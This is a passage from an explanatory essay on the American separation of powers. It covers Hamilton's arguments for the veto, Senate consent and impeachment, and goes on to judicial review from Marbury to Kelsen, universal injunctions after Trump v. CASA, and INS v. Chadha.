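A law that expires is different, because it ends if the branches do nothing. Montesquieu wanted the legislature to grant taxes and the command of the armed forces one year at a time, so that the executive would remain dependent on it. Suppose a programme falls to 0 whenever its funding lapses. The president in the example would then accept anything up to 100, and the legislature could again enact 80. Annual renewal makes agreement more likely, but it does so by weakening the president's veto.

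### Hamilton's defence of the veto

Under the Constitution, a president who objects to a bill returns it to Congress with his reasons. The bill still becomes law if two thirds of each chamber then vote for it. Alexander Hamilton defended this arrangement in *The Federalist 73* (March 1788).

Hamilton argued mainly that the president needs the veto to protect his office. Without it, Congress could take away his powers one law at a time, or destroy them with a single vote. Hamilton thought the president should have this defence even if legislatures had never shown any tendency to encroach, because no branch ought to be at the mercy of another.

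The veto could not protect a president who depended on Congress for his income. As Hamilton put it, "a power over a man's support is a power over his will". The Constitution therefore fixes the president's salary for the term, so that Congress cannot cut it to punish him or raise it to reward him.

Hamilton's second argument was that the veto would stop some bad laws, whether or not they threatened the presidency. Critics had objected that one man is unlikely to be wiser or more virtuous than a whole legislature. Hamilton replied that the president could catch some of the legislature's mistakes without being either, because legislators sometimes act in haste or under the influence of a faction, and he would examine their bills again from a different position. Bad motives, he added, are more likely to affect the parts of government at different times than all at once.

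This second argument goes well beyond Madison's case for checks, which was that they let each branch defend its boundaries. A president who vetoes a foolish tax protects the public, even when the tax doesn't threaten his own office. A constitution designed only to keep each branch within its boundaries could have limited the veto to bills that encroach on the executive.

A veto can stop good laws as well as bad ones. Hamilton accepted this because American legislatures passed too many laws and changed them too often. He believed that any institution that tended to keep things as they were would do more good than harm. That was a judgment about American government in the 1780s, and it is less convincing where the existing law is bad or circumstances have changed. In the example, a veto protects a law at 55 whether 55 is a sensible compromise or an old mistake.

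Hamilton also had to answer the charge that presidents would never dare to use the veto. British monarchs had an absolute veto but had not used it for a long time. In *The Federalist 69*, Hamilton explained that the Crown had instead learned to win over a majority in one of the two houses, which let the king get his way without provoking the country. The king therefore still influenced legislation, but he did so before a bill reached him.

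An American president, elected for four years, would have even more reason than a king to be cautious about vetoing bills. Hamilton argued that the possibility of an override would make him bolder. Returning a bill for reconsideration is less provocative than rejecting it outright, and if the veto succeeds, more than a third of at least one chamber will have shared the responsibility. A veto that can be overridden might therefore accomplish more than an absolute one, because the president would be more willing to use it.

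In the policy example, the absolute veto is stronger if the president would use it, since it holds the legislature to 70 while the qualified veto holds it only to 74. But if legislators know that the president is too timid to use an absolute veto, they will pass 80. The qualified veto is the better protection only when the president is willing to use it and enough legislators share his view.

Gilberg notes in *Wilsonian Doctrine & Separation of Powers* that Hamilton had earlier supported an absolute veto at the Constitutional Convention on 4 June 1787. Gilberg also warns against reading the essays in *The Federalist*, which were written to win ratification, as a full record of what their authors privately preferred. This calls for caution about Hamilton's motives but does not weaken his reasoning about timid presidents.

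He expected much of the veto's effect to be invisible, because legislators who know that a president may refuse a bill will sometimes not pass it. In the example, the legislature proposes 70 and the president signs, so the veto moves the law by ten points without being used. Counting vetoes therefore does not measure the power, since a low count may mean that legislators anticipated the president's objections, agreed with him, or knew he would not resist.

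### The Senate's consent

For appointments and treaties, the president proposes and the Senate decides whether to agree. The appointments clause, which Hamilton quoted at the start of *The Federalist 76*, covers ambassadors, Supreme Court judges and other officers of the United States. The president nominates them, then appoints them with the Senate's "advice and consent". A simple majority can confirm a nominee, but a treaty needs two thirds of the senators present.

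The reversal of roles greatly favours the president. Suppose an agency's policy depends on the views of its head and will remain at 30 while the post is vacant. As before, the president wants 50 and the Senate majority wants 80. The president can nominate someone who favours 50, and the senators will confirm that person because they prefer 50 to 30. With the same preferences and starting point, he had to accept 70 or 74 when Congress made the proposal.

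In *The Federalist 76*, Hamilton expected the Senate to reject few nominees, and only for special and strong reasons. He reasoned that a rejection might disgrace the nominee and seem to insult the president's judgment, and that senators would have no assurance that the next nominee would suit them better.

Hamilton still thought the Senate's consent was worth requiring, because a president who had to defend his choices before another body would be less inclined to nominate relatives, personal favourites or people from his own state. He described this effect as powerful but generally silent, much like the one he had claimed for the veto. It is hard to measure, because a Senate that approves nearly everyone may have deterred many bad nominations or none. Its voting record would look the same in both cases, so evidence of deterrence has to come from the names that presidents considered and dropped.

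The Pennsylvania minority had wanted a separate council to advise the president. Hamilton opposed letting any council make appointments. He argued that a council small enough to be affordable would also be small enough for its members to conspire. One man's friends might be easy to satisfy, but a dozen or twenty members would trade votes to get their own friends jobs. Senators can do some of the same bargaining by supporting one nominee in return for another, but they have a weaker position than council members with a right to choose, because a president can decline to nominate their friends.

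Hamilton also cited the limits of the Senate's power to answer the complaint that senators would be biased judges when they tried officials whom they had approved. In *The Federalist 66*, he argued that senators only accept or refuse the president's choice. They may vote for a nominee while preferring someone else, because they have no positive objection and cannot expect their own favourite to come next. He concluded that they should feel no special loyalty to the person they confirm. This is plausible for an obscure official, but less so for a nominee whom senators of the president's party have spent weeks defending in public.

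Hamilton also argued that the Senate's role would make the administration more stable, a benefit that presidents and courts later removed. In *The Federalist 77*, he assumed that the president would need the Senate's consent to dismiss officials as well as to appoint them, so a new president could not replace everyone at once. But in 1789 Madison told the House of Representatives that the president had an absolute power to remove executive officers, and that Congress could not give the Senate a check on it. The Heritage Foundation's note recounts that the Supreme Court took a similar position in *Myers v. United States* (1926), when it refused to let the Senate take part in removals.

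Without a role in removals, the Senate can influence who enters an office but not how long that person stays. A president can dismiss an official whom the senators admire, and although they can reject a replacement, they cannot reinstate the official.

Treaties are harder to approve than nominees because they need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A two-thirds vote also lets Congress override a veto and legislate without the president's agreement, but for treaties the requirement protects the minority, because a little over a third of the senators can block an agreement that the president and most of the Senate support. The Pennsylvania dissenters had worried that ten senators could bind the country if attendance was low. When all senators attend, the rule is a much more serious obstacle, and it gives a president a strong reason to look for a way to avoid the vote.

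### Acting without consent

A consent requirement restrains a president only if he cannot achieve much the same result without consent. The Constitution itself allows some appointments without a Senate vote. Congress may by law let the president, the courts or the heads of departments appoint "inferior officers" on their own. The president may also fill vacancies alone while the Senate is in recess, although these commissions expire at the end of the Senate's next session.

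A president can also leave a post to an acting official, who does the work without being confirmed to that post. Suppose, in the policy example, that an agency's policy is at 55 and will stay there while the post is vacant. The Senate, which wants 80, will refuse a nominee who favours 50. But if the president first installs an acting head who favours 50, the policy moves to 50 immediately, and the acting head will keep it there even if the Senate rejects the nominee.

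The senators still vote in this case, but their vote loses most of its value because the president has changed what happens when they refuse consent. They could regain some of that value by limiting how long acting officials may serve, but the limit would have to pass both chambers as a bill, which the president can veto.

Presidents can also make executive agreements with foreign governments without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. Some of these agreements rest on a statute, so Congress has consented to them in another form. Others rest on the president's own constitutional powers, and a president can make them even if the Senate has refused to consider a treaty on the subject.

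Presidents can also avoid seeking consent by classifying an act as one that does not require it. In 1793 George Washington proclaimed that the United States would stay out of the war between France and Britain. Hamilton defended the proclamation as an executive act, arguing that the president was carrying out the law of nations. Madison answered that only Congress could declare neutrality, and that two independent branches could not sensibly share the same power. According to the Heritage Foundation's note, this contradicted Madison's earlier support for partial agency.

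The two men had defended blended powers together five years earlier, but they now disagreed over whether this act fell under a blended power. A rule that requires consent for treaties or laws does not necessarily define either term. If the president decides what counts as a treaty or a law, he can often decide whether he needs anyone's consent.

Congress can also give up its position by delegating. When it passes a broad statute and leaves the details to the executive, officials can make rules without a new vote. Suppose a statute lets the president choose the policy in the earlier example, and he sets it at 50. A legislature that wants 80 must now pass a bill to change it, and he will veto the bill. With the override pivot at 52, the legislature can obtain at most 54.

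Delegation gives the president something close to the power to enact laws, and he can then veto bills that would undo the rules he makes. Congress tried to keep control by reserving a right to cancel executive decisions by its own vote, until the Supreme Court struck down this "legislative veto" in 1983. Montesquieu trusted a king with a veto because the king could only refuse laws. That reason does not apply to a president who can also make rules under a broad statute.

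### Why judges have no part in the veto

The framers could have blended the branches further by giving judges a share in the veto. In New York, the governor shared it with senior judges in the council of revision. The Convention of 1787 instead followed Massachusetts, where the governor held the veto alone.

Hamilton reported in *The Federalist 73* that New York's council had used its veto freely and often with success, and that some of its fiercest opponents had come to admire it. He also argued that errors become less likely when more people in different situations examine a measure, which implies that the council should have been better than a single executive at catching mistakes. Judges would have brought legal knowledge to the task, and a president would have been less timid with several of them beside him.

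Hamilton nevertheless gave two reasons for leaving judges out of the veto. First, a judge who had already given an opinion on a bill might be biased when later interpreting it as law. Second, judges who regularly worked with the executive might adopt its political aims, and the two branches might gradually combine. He concluded that judges could hardly be kept too separate from any work other than interpreting the laws.

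Hamilton wrote that these reasons "may be imagined", so he was justifying the Convention's choice rather than reporting what the delegates had said. Both reasons support separation, but they appear in an essay that defends the president's share in legislation. Hamilton treated blending as a remedy for particular dangers. The president needed a veto because the legislature could otherwise absorb his office, but he did not need judges to share the veto, and involving them would have endangered their independence.

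His concern about bias seems to conflict with his confidence in senators. If a senator can confirm an official and later judge him fairly, a judge might be able to let a bill pass and later judge it fairly too. But the senator decides two different questions, first whether a nominee is fit for office and then, at a later trial, what he did there. A judge on a council of revision might have to decide the same question twice. He might reject a bill as unconstitutional, see the legislature enact it over the council's objection, and then have to rule on its constitutionality in court, where one side would know his answer in advance.

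## Judgment after the act: impeachment and judicial review

Hamilton did not want judges to help veto a bill that they might later have to interpret in court. For much the same reason, he opposed having the Supreme Court try impeachments. An official whom the Senate removes can still face an ordinary criminal trial, and Hamilton thought the same judges should not decide both cases.

Vetoes and confirmation votes can stop an act before it takes effect, while impeachment and judicial review allow one branch to judge what another has already done. Congress can impeach officials, and courts can review statutes and executive acts.

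### From accusation to removal

Impeachment begins when the House of Representatives votes, by a simple majority, to accuse an official. The House may accuse the president, the vice president or any civil officer, including federal judges. It must allege treason, bribery or "other high Crimes and Misdemeanors". The law professors Shane, Bruff and Kinkopf list the meaning of that phrase first among the major questions the Constitution's brief text leaves open.

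The House then appoints some of its members, called managers, to prosecute the case before the Senate. Senators sit under oath, and the chief justice presides if the accused is the president. Conviction requires the votes of two thirds of the senators present. If all 100 attend, that is 67 votes, so 34 senators can block a conviction.

A convicted official loses the office, and the Senate may also bar that person from holding another. It cannot fine or imprison anyone, though a criminal court may later do so for the same conduct. The president's pardon power does not extend to impeachment, so it cannot undo a conviction by the Senate.

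### Why senators hold the trial

The pure doctrine would have a court try impeachments. Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 65* (March 1788) that the Senate should try them because impeachable offences are "political", meaning that they abuse a public trust and injure society as a whole. He therefore thought the nation's representatives should conduct the inquiry. The model was Britain, where the House of Commons accused and the House of Lords judged. Several American states had copied this arrangement.

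Hamilton doubted that the Supreme Court could try impeachments. Its judges might lack the courage to acquit someone whom the people's representatives had accused, and the public might not accept the acquittal if they did. He also thought the court was too small. In an ordinary criminal case, strict rules define the offence and a jury stands between the judges and the accused. An impeachment trial has neither, so he did not want a few people to hold such wide discretion over someone's reputation.

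Hamilton also opposed having the Supreme Court try impeachments because the same judges could later hear the official's criminal case. Judges who had removed an official for taking bribes would probably find him guilty of bribery in the criminal trial too, and they could influence a jury. The official would lose the benefit of two independent trials. Adding the judges to the Senate for impeachments would have created the same problem. Hamilton considered a separate court of outsiders, but expected it to be expensive if its members were permanent and slow if they had to travel from all over the country.

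Hamilton's argument about the second trial relies on the separation of powers. He supported letting the Senate exercise a judicial function partly so that the courts could hold that trial without having prejudged the case. The rest of his argument is about which body would try impeachments least badly. He admitted that impeachments would divide the public into parties and that there would always be a great danger of the stronger party deciding the verdict. He offered no remedy for this, but he gave reasons to think that judges would handle it worse than the Senate.

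### Accuser and judge at once

Giving Congress both the accusation and the trial seems to make it a judge in its own case. Hamilton replied in *The Federalist 66* that the Constitution divides these roles between the two chambers, so the same people never both accuse and judge, and a faction that controls one chamber cannot convict anyone by itself. He added that requiring a two-thirds vote to convict would give the innocent all the protection they could want.

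Hamilton also accused some of his New York opponents of inconsistency. They complained that the federal constitution mixed legislative and judicial power, yet they praised their own state's constitution, under which the senate, sitting with the chancellor and the judges of the state's supreme court, tried impeachments and heard the final appeal in every kind of case. The senators outnumbered the judges so heavily that, in his view, the state's highest judicial authority belonged to its senate.

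Dividing the impeachment power between the House and the Senate protects an official mainly when the two chambers disagree. In February 2024 the House impeached Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary of homeland security, on charges of refusing to comply with the law and breaching the public trust. The Senate, which the other party controlled, dismissed the charges in April without a trial.

The division between the chambers gave President Andrew Johnson much less protection in 1868, because his opponents controlled both by wide margins. The House impeached him for dismissing Edwin Stanton, the secretary of war, in alleged violation of the Tenure of Office Act. The act required the Senate's consent to such dismissals, so the senators were judging an offence against their own chamber's power. One of them, Benjamin Wade, was next in line for the presidency and voted to convict. Johnson survived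 because conviction required a two-thirds majority, and the vote of thirty-five to nineteen fell one short.

The Pennsylvania minority complained that nobody outside the Senate could try a senator. Hamilton addressed the hardest version of this complaint, in which senators join the president in making a corrupt treaty and then sit in judgment on it. He replied that no government punishes two thirds of an assembly for the way they voted, and that a majority of the House could not be expected to impeach itself for passing a tyrannical law. If a few leading senators had taken bribes and misled the rest, he expected their colleagues to sacrifice them readily to escape the public's anger.

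The only impeachment of a senator partly supports his view. In 1797 the House impeached William Blount of Tennessee for conspiring to help Britain seize Spanish territory. The Senate expelled Blount under its power over its own membership, so the House's power to accuse was not needed to remove him. The Senate then dismissed the charges for lack of jurisdiction.

### The federal record

The U.S. House's *List of Individuals Impeached by the House of Representatives* records 22 impeachments of 21 people, because Donald Trump was impeached twice.

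| Office | Impeachments | Convicted | Acquitted | Ended without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal judge | 15 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| President | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Cabinet secretary | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Senator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 8 | 9 | 5 |

Hamilton defended impeachment as an essential check on encroachments by the executive, but the Senate has convicted only judges. One likely reason is life tenure. Voters can replace a president and a president can dismiss a cabinet secretary, but a judge who refuses to resign keeps the post until Congress acts. Harry Claiborne, whom the Senate removed in 1986, had kept his judgeship after a criminal conviction.

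Most of the convictions have concerned personal unfitness or corruption. John Pickering of New Hampshire was the first judge removed, in 1804. The Federal Judicial Center's *Impeachments of Federal Judges* lists the charges against him as mental instability and intoxication on the bench, which suggests that senators were willing from early on to remove a judge for incapacity as well as for crime. The Senate convicted no one between 1936 and 1986.

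A criminal trial and an impeachment trial can end differently, as they did for Alcee Hastings, a federal judge in Florida. In 1983 a jury acquitted him of conspiring to solicit a bribe. Congress later reexamined the matter, and in 1989 the Senate removed him for perjury and conspiracy. The Senate had barred two earlier judges from future office but did not bar Hastings, and he won a seat in the House in 1992.

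The number of removals understates the power of impeachment. Three judges resigned after the House had impeached them, which ended their cases. The count of impeachments also omits President Richard Nixon, who resigned in August 1974 after a House committee had approved articles against him but before the full House voted. As with vetoes, nobody can count the acts that officials avoided for fear of impeachment.

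Two impeachment attempts failed in the House in the autumn of 2026. On 15 September, the House voted 232 to 147 to set aside articles of impeachment against President Trump over his immigration crackdown. Gold reported in *House kills bid to impeach Trump as Democrats split* that 46 Democrats voted "present", including party leaders who objected that no investigation had preceded the charges.

The other attempt was against Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary. The articles of impeachment accused him of high crimes over the war with Iran and strikes on alleged drug boats. On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send them to a committee, which virtually guaranteed that they would expire with the session, according to NPR's *House votes to effectively end the impeachment effort against Pete Hegseth* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and could then impeach him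 without any Republican votes. Mother Jones' *Hegseth will probably be impeached next year* (2026) puts their Senate majority at 56 to 44, so they would need eleven Republicans to convict him if every senator attended.

### Who reviews the Senate

An official convicted by the Senate in an unfair trial might hope that a court would set the verdict aside. Walter Nixon, a federal judge in Mississippi, asked the courts to overturn his Senate conviction in *Nixon v. United States* (1993). A jury had earlier convicted him of making false statements to a grand jury, but he refused to resign and continued to collect his judicial salary in prison until the Senate removed him in 1989.

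The Senate had appointed a committee to hear the witnesses instead of the full chamber. Over four days, the committee took evidence from ten people, including Nixon. The other senators received a transcript and a report, read written briefs and listened to closing arguments before they voted. The Constitution gives the Senate the power to "try" impeachments, and Nixon argued that trying a case means hearing the evidence.

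The Supreme Court held that no court could decide whether he was right. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that the Constitution gives the Senate the "sole" power to try impeachments, and that a court reviewing the trial would take away part of that power. He found the word "try" too imprecise to supply a standard. Because the Constitution imposes three precise requirements on the Senate (the oath, the two-thirds vote and the chief justice's role when a president is on trial), Rehnquist inferred that the framers had meant to add no others.

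Rehnquist also relied on checks and balances. He described impeachment as the only check that Congress was meant to have on the judiciary. If judges could overturn impeachment convictions, they would make the final decision in the only procedure for removing judges. Nixon objected that nothing would then check the Senate. Rehnquist answered with two safeguards that Hamilton had identified. The House accuses and the Senate judges, and conviction requires a two-thirds vote.

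Justice White agreed that Nixon should lose, but only because he thought the Senate had tried him. He would have let courts enforce a minimum standard. At the hearing, a judge had asked the government's lawyer whether the Senate could convict someone, without any procedure, of being "a bad guy". The lawyer said that under his theory the answer was yes. White considered such a case extremely unlikely, and Justice Stevens thought that, out of respect for the Senate, the Court should not assume it would ever happen.

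The ruling stops judges from protecting one another, but it applies equally to presidents and cabinet secretaries, where that danger does not arise. For them, the argument from checks and balances is weaker, and the decision rests more on the word "sole" and on the confusion a lawsuit over a removal would cause, since the country might not know for months who held the office.

### Brutus and the judges' last word

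Congress can remove judges, but it has not used impeachment to correct their rulings. In 1804 the House impeached Samuel Chase, a Supreme Court justice, for conducting trials arbitrarily and oppressively. Historians commonly read his acquittal the following year as establishing that judges should not be removed for their decisions.

An Anti-Federalist who wrote as "Brutus" had anticipated this limit in essays in a New York newspaper in early 1788. He argued that Congress could impeach judges only for crimes, and that an honest mistake about the meaning of the Constitution is not a crime. English judges also had secure posts, but the House of Lords could reverse their judgments and Parliament could change the law they applied. Brutus wrote that American judges would soon feel "independent of heaven itself", because they would be able to declare a statute void and Congress could not overrule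 them by passing another.

Brutus argued that whoever has the final say on the Constitution is supreme over the legislature, because they control what it may enact. He did not claim that a court legislates when it refuses to apply a statute. He also expected judges to read federal powers broadly and Congress to adopt the principles they laid down, so that their decisions would gradually enlarge what Congress attempted.

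### Hamilton and Marbury

Hamilton answered in *The Federalist 78*, published in May 1788. He compared legislators to agents acting under a written commission from the people. An agent has no authority to exceed the commission, so a statute that contradicts the Constitution is void. Somebody must decide whether a statute contradicts it, and giving legislators the final decision on their own statutes would place the agent above the employer.

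He then argued that choosing between conflicting laws is ordinary work for a court. When two statutes conflict, a judge has to apply one of them and normally picks the later, which isn't considered legislating. When a statute conflicts with the Constitution, the judge must also choose, and the Constitution, as the higher law, prevails even if the statute is more recent.

Hamilton answered the objection that judges would use the Constitution as a pretext for enforcing their own preferences. Judges could do the same with an ordinary statute, he wrote, so if the risk counted against judicial review, it would also count against having judges separate from the legislature.

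This reply leaves out Brutus's worry that a misreading of the Constitution is harder to correct than a misreading of a statute. Congress can pass a clearer statute, but the usual remedy for a misread Constitution is an amendment, which needs two thirds of both chambers and three quarters of the states. Hamilton trusted in the weakness of the courts, which he said had "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and depended on the executive to carry out their decisions.

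The Supreme Court adopted Hamilton's reasoning in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). At the end of his term, President John Adams had appointed William Marbury a justice of the peace, but nobody had delivered the signed commission. The new secretary of state, James Madison, withheld it. Marbury went directly to the Supreme Court for an order compelling Madison to deliver it.

Chief Justice John Marshall found that Marbury had a right to the commission and that the law ought to give him a remedy, but that the Court could not provide it. Marshall read the Judiciary Act of 1789 as allowing people to start such cases in the Supreme Court. The Constitution allows only a few kinds of case to begin there, and Marbury's was not among them. The Court therefore disregarded that part of the statute and dismissed the case.

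*Marbury* is an easy case for the view that judicial review stays within the judicial function. The statute concerned the Court's own procedure, and by refusing to apply it, the Court turned down a power that Congress had offered. The case would have been harder if the statute had been a tax or a criminal law that the executive was ready to enforce.

### Kelsen's negative legislator

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen stated the opposite view most clearly. He had helped draft Austria's 1920 constitution, which created a special court that could annul statutes. In an essay published in French in 1928, he argued that a court that annuls a statute is legislating. Like a parliament repealing a law, the court makes a general rule that the earlier rule no longer applies. He called such a court a "negative legislator".

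Kelsen did not think this made the court equivalent to a parliament. A parliament can choose freely among many possible laws, whereas the constitution determines when the court must annul one, so the court mostly applies law and creates only a little. He still took the legislative character of the power seriously, and later gave it as the reason the Austrian parliament elected the court's members, whereas the executive appointed other judges.

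Kelsen also denied that his court violated the separation of powers. He thought the main reason to divide power among several bodies was to let them control one another, and that isolating them mattered much less. He was defending checks and balances, though he called this separation of powers. A believer in the pure doctrine could accept everything he said about annulment and still conclude that no court should have the power to annul.

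### Who a ruling binds

The two accounts fit different kinds of ruling. If a court finds a tax unconstitutional and refuses to make one merchant pay it, the statute remains in force, and another court may still apply it to another merchant. Hamilton's description is accurate here, and Kelsen agreed that such a court decides a single case without repealing the statute.

This kind of ruling may even be consistent with the pure doctrine, because it resembles a negative check. A judge who declines to enforce a tax does much the same as a prosecutor who declines to bring charges. The comparison works only while the judge refuses to act, because ordering the tax collector to return the merchant's money means giving instructions to the executive.

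Precedent extends the effect of a ruling beyond the parties. Lower courts follow the Supreme Court, so once it has refused to apply a statute to one person, the statute becomes almost unenforceable against anyone. But the ruling does not repeal the statute, as a minimum-wage law for women in the District of Columbia showed. The Court held the law unconstitutional in 1923, then overruled that decision in 1937 in a case from another jurisdiction. The attorney general advised that the old law was enforceable again, although Congress had never re-enacted it.

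If the court voids the tax for everyone, as Austria's constitutional court can, Kelsen's description fits better, because no merchant owes the tax and the court would not revive it by changing its mind later. The Austrian court can also postpone the end of a law to give parliament time to replace it. That power is hard to explain under Hamilton's theory, because if an unconstitutional statute was never valid, a judge who only recognises this has no reason to let it operate for another six months. Choosing the date requires the kind of judgment about public convenience that legislators make when they repeal a law.

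Judicial review therefore mixes functions more when a court annuls a statute generally than when it refuses to apply the statute in one case. Brutus's objection applies to both, because judges who can only refuse to enforce laws case by case may still have the last word.

### The French ban of 1790

A strict separationist who agrees with Kelsen about annulment has to forbid courts from annulling statutes, as France did long before he wrote. Under the monarchy, high courts called *parlements* registered royal edicts before applying them, and often used this role to obstruct reform. The revolutionaries did not want their new courts to obstruct an elected assembly in the same way.

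The law of 16–24 August 1790 forbade courts to take any part in legislative power, "directly or indirectly", or to prevent or suspend the execution of laws. It thus treated blocking a law as a way of sharing in legislation, and Eisenmann later took the same view of the veto. The law also declared judicial functions separate from administrative ones. Judges could not disturb the work of administrators in any way or summon them to court over their official acts.

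The ban oddly gave judicial work to the other branches. Judges were supposed to send questions about the meaning of a law to the legislature, so that they would not make new law by interpreting the old one. Legislators could then settle the point on which a pending lawsuit depended. France did not completely abandon this practice until 1837.

Complaints against officials went to other officials, since the courts could not hear them. For much of the nineteenth century, ministers decided many disputes that involved their own departments. The Council of State, which Bonaparte set up in 1799 to advise the government, examined appeals, but until 1872 the head of state formally made most of the decisions. Citizens got real protection only as the Council's members, who were administrators, gradually became independent judges in practice. The Council now regularly annuls acts of the government.

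Statutes remained beyond challenge for much longer. In 1795 Sieyès proposed a constitutional jury that could annul unconstitutional acts, but the assembly rejected the idea. The constitution of 1958 created the first effective reviewing body, the Constitutional Council, mainly to keep parliament from legislating on matters reserved for the executive. At first only the president, the prime minister and the heads of the two chambers could refer an ordinary law to it, and only before the law came into force, so review worked rather like a veto on legal grounds.

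The Council's role then grew in stages. In 1971 it struck down part of a law for violating freedom of association, which made individual rights a ground of review. A 1974 amendment let sixty deputies or sixty senators refer a law, so the opposition could use the procedure. Since March 2010, parties to a lawsuit have been able to challenge a statute already in force. Their court can pass the question to one of the country's two highest courts, which decides whether to send it to the Council.

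If the Council finds the statute unconstitutional, the statute is repealed under the constitution, either at once or from a later date that the Council chooses. France has therefore adopted something close to Kelsen's design. Ordinary French judges still cannot strike down a statute as unconstitutional, so part of the ban of 1790 survives.

### Universal injunctions

American courts have no general power to repeal a statute, but they can block its enforcement with an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Injunctions traditionally protected only the people who had sued, but trial judges began issuing universal injunctions, which forbid the government to enforce a law or policy against anyone.

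These orders were rare before this century. By one count, judges issued about 127 between 1963 and 2023, 96 of them under the four presidents from George W. Bush to Joe Biden. Judges issued roughly 25 more in the first hundred days of Trump's second term. Three of those stopped an executive order that denied citizenship to some children born in the United States, depending on their parents' immigration status.

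In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the government asked the Supreme Court to limit the injunctions to the people, organisations and states that had sued, but not to decide whether the order was lawful. By six votes to three, the Court agreed that universal injunctions probably exceeded the judges' authority. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that the Judiciary Act of 1789 gave federal courts only the kinds of remedy that English courts of equity offered at the time. Those courts granted injunctions but generally confined them to the parties.

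The challengers answered that courts have always been able to give "complete relief". Barrett accepted this, but only as between the parties to the case. Her example was a neighbour who plays loud music at night. If a court orders the music off, the whole street benefits, because there is no way to silence it for the plaintiff alone. An order on citizenship is easier to limit to the plaintiff, because protecting one pregnant woman's child gives her complete relief even if the order covers no other children.

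The government also complained that it was unfair for its opponents to need only one win, in any court in the country, while it had to win everywhere. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, argued that the citizenship order was plainly unconstitutional and that the executive had no right to enforce such an order against anyone. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson went further and argued that courts must be able to make the executive obey the law in general. Barrett replied that if a judge in Alabama held a criminal statute unconstitutional, prosecutors in Maryland could surely still enforce it.

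Much of this reasoning resembles Hamilton's, since it treats a court as a body that settles disputes between parties. But the Court decided the case by interpreting a statute and expressly left open whether the Constitution forbids universal relief. It therefore did not hold that a judge who grants such relief is legislating. If the Constitution permits universal injunctions, Congress could authorise them by statute.

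A commentator on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, called the decision a landmark shift in administrative law but noted that open questions could limit its practical effect. The Court had not ruled on whether another statute lets judges set aside an agency's regulations entirely. It had also left the lower courts to decide what would give complete relief to the states, whose officials would otherwise have to check the parentage and birthplace of children who moved across state lines. And it had described the class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of a larger group, as the proper way to protect many people at once.

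Lower courts soon used two of these openings. In July 2025 a federal judge in New Hampshire provisionally certified a class of affected children and blocked the citizenship order for all of them. The same month, a federal appeals court in the West upheld a nationwide injunction because it thought nothing narrower would protect the states that had sued, and another in Boston reached a similar result in October. In December the Supreme Court agreed to review the New Hampshire case, which raised the question it had left undecided in *CASA*, whether the order was legal.

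A class action differs from a universal injunction because a final judgment binds the whole class. If the government wins, it does not have to defend the same policy against each member in turn. This answers the complaint that challengers need to win only once. But the class still makes it harder to separate judging from legislating. The New Hampshire judge's class included children not yet born, identified only by a general description. An order protecting everyone who will ever fit a description covers almost the same people as a repeal would, even though the court issued it in a case between parties.

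## When courts strike down a check in the name of separation

Judges who can review statutes also decide which checks the other branches may create. The Constitution lists the president's veto, the Senate's consent and impeachment. Congress has added others by statute, often to restrain how officials use powers it has given them. In five leading cases between 1976 and 1998, the Supreme Court considered such checks and struck down four of them.

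### Commissioners chosen by Congress

After the Watergate scandal, Congress created the Federal Election Commission to enforce new limits on campaign money. The president chose two of its six voting members, and leaders of the House and Senate chose the other four. Both chambers had to confirm all six. A president seeking re-election has an interest in who polices the campaign, and this kept him from choosing the whole commission.

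In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court held that commissioners who write binding rules and bring lawsuits are officers of the United States. The Constitution lets presidents, courts and heads of departments, but not legislators, appoint such officers. People chosen by Congress could still gather information, since Congress may do that itself. The Court accepted that it was reasonable to fear a commission chosen by the president, but observed that candidates running against sitting members of Congress had as much to fear from one chosen by Congress.

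No justice dissented from the ruling on the appointments. Congress then let the president choose all six members with the Senate's consent, which replaced a check absent from the Constitution's text with one listed there.

### The legislative veto

Jagdish Chadha, born in Kenya to Indian parents, came to the United States as a student and stayed after his visa expired in 1972. The law let the attorney general suspend the deportation of people of good character who had lived in the country for seven years and would suffer extreme hardship if they had to leave. In 1974 an immigration judge used this authority to suspend Chadha's deportation. But the law also let either chamber of Congress cancel a suspension by passing a resolution. In December 1975 the House cancelled six suspensions from a list of 340, including Chadha's, without a debate or a recorded vote.

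Before 1940, Congress had to pass a private law for each person it wanted to spare from deportation. It then delegated these decisions to the attorney general but kept the power to veto them. Over about fifty years, Congress put nearly 300 such vetoes into statutes on many other subjects, from arms sales to trade regulation. This arrangement reversed the roles Montesquieu had given the two branches, since the legislature could now block the executive's decisions.

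The pollution example, in which the president wants 50 and Congress wants 80, shows how the legislative veto limited the president. Suppose the rule stands at 70 and a statute lets the president's officials change it. If either chamber of Congress can cancel a change, the officials cannot lower the rule, so it stays at 70. If neither can, the officials will set it at 50, and Congress can raise it no higher than 54 by overriding the president's veto.

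Chief Justice Warren Burger's majority opinion in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) held that the House's resolution was legislative, so it needed the Senate's agreement and had to go to the president for signature or veto. The resolution changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress, because it obliged the attorney general to deport a man he had allowed to stay. Without the legislative veto clause, Congress could have done this only by passing a law.

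Burger added that the framers had stated explicitly when one chamber could act alone, as they did for impeachments, appointments and treaties. None of these exceptions covered the resolution against Chadha, so it had no effect and he could stay.

Burger's test would seem to make the attorney general's decision to suspend a deportation legislative too, since it also changes someone's legal rights. Burger answered that an official who applies a statute is executing it, even if the result resembles lawmaking, and that courts can stop an official who exceeds the statute. His answer is more convincing for a decision about one immigrant than for a regulation under a statute so broad that hardly any rule would exceed it.

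Justice Byron White, in dissent, thought the ruling left Congress with two bad choices. It could try to write statutes detailed enough to cover every circumstance, or hand lawmaking to the executive and the agencies without a check. He found it odd that the Constitution should permit Congress to delegate so much power but forbid it to keep a veto over how officials used that power.

White also argued that the veto respected the purpose of the rules on passing laws. Chadha was deportable under a statute that both chambers and a president had approved. His status could change permanently only if the attorney general proposed it and neither chamber objected, so the executive, the House and the Senate all still had to accept a departure from existing law. The argument is strong on who could block a change but weaker as an account of the text, because a chamber that takes no action on a list of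 340 names has not voted to approve them.

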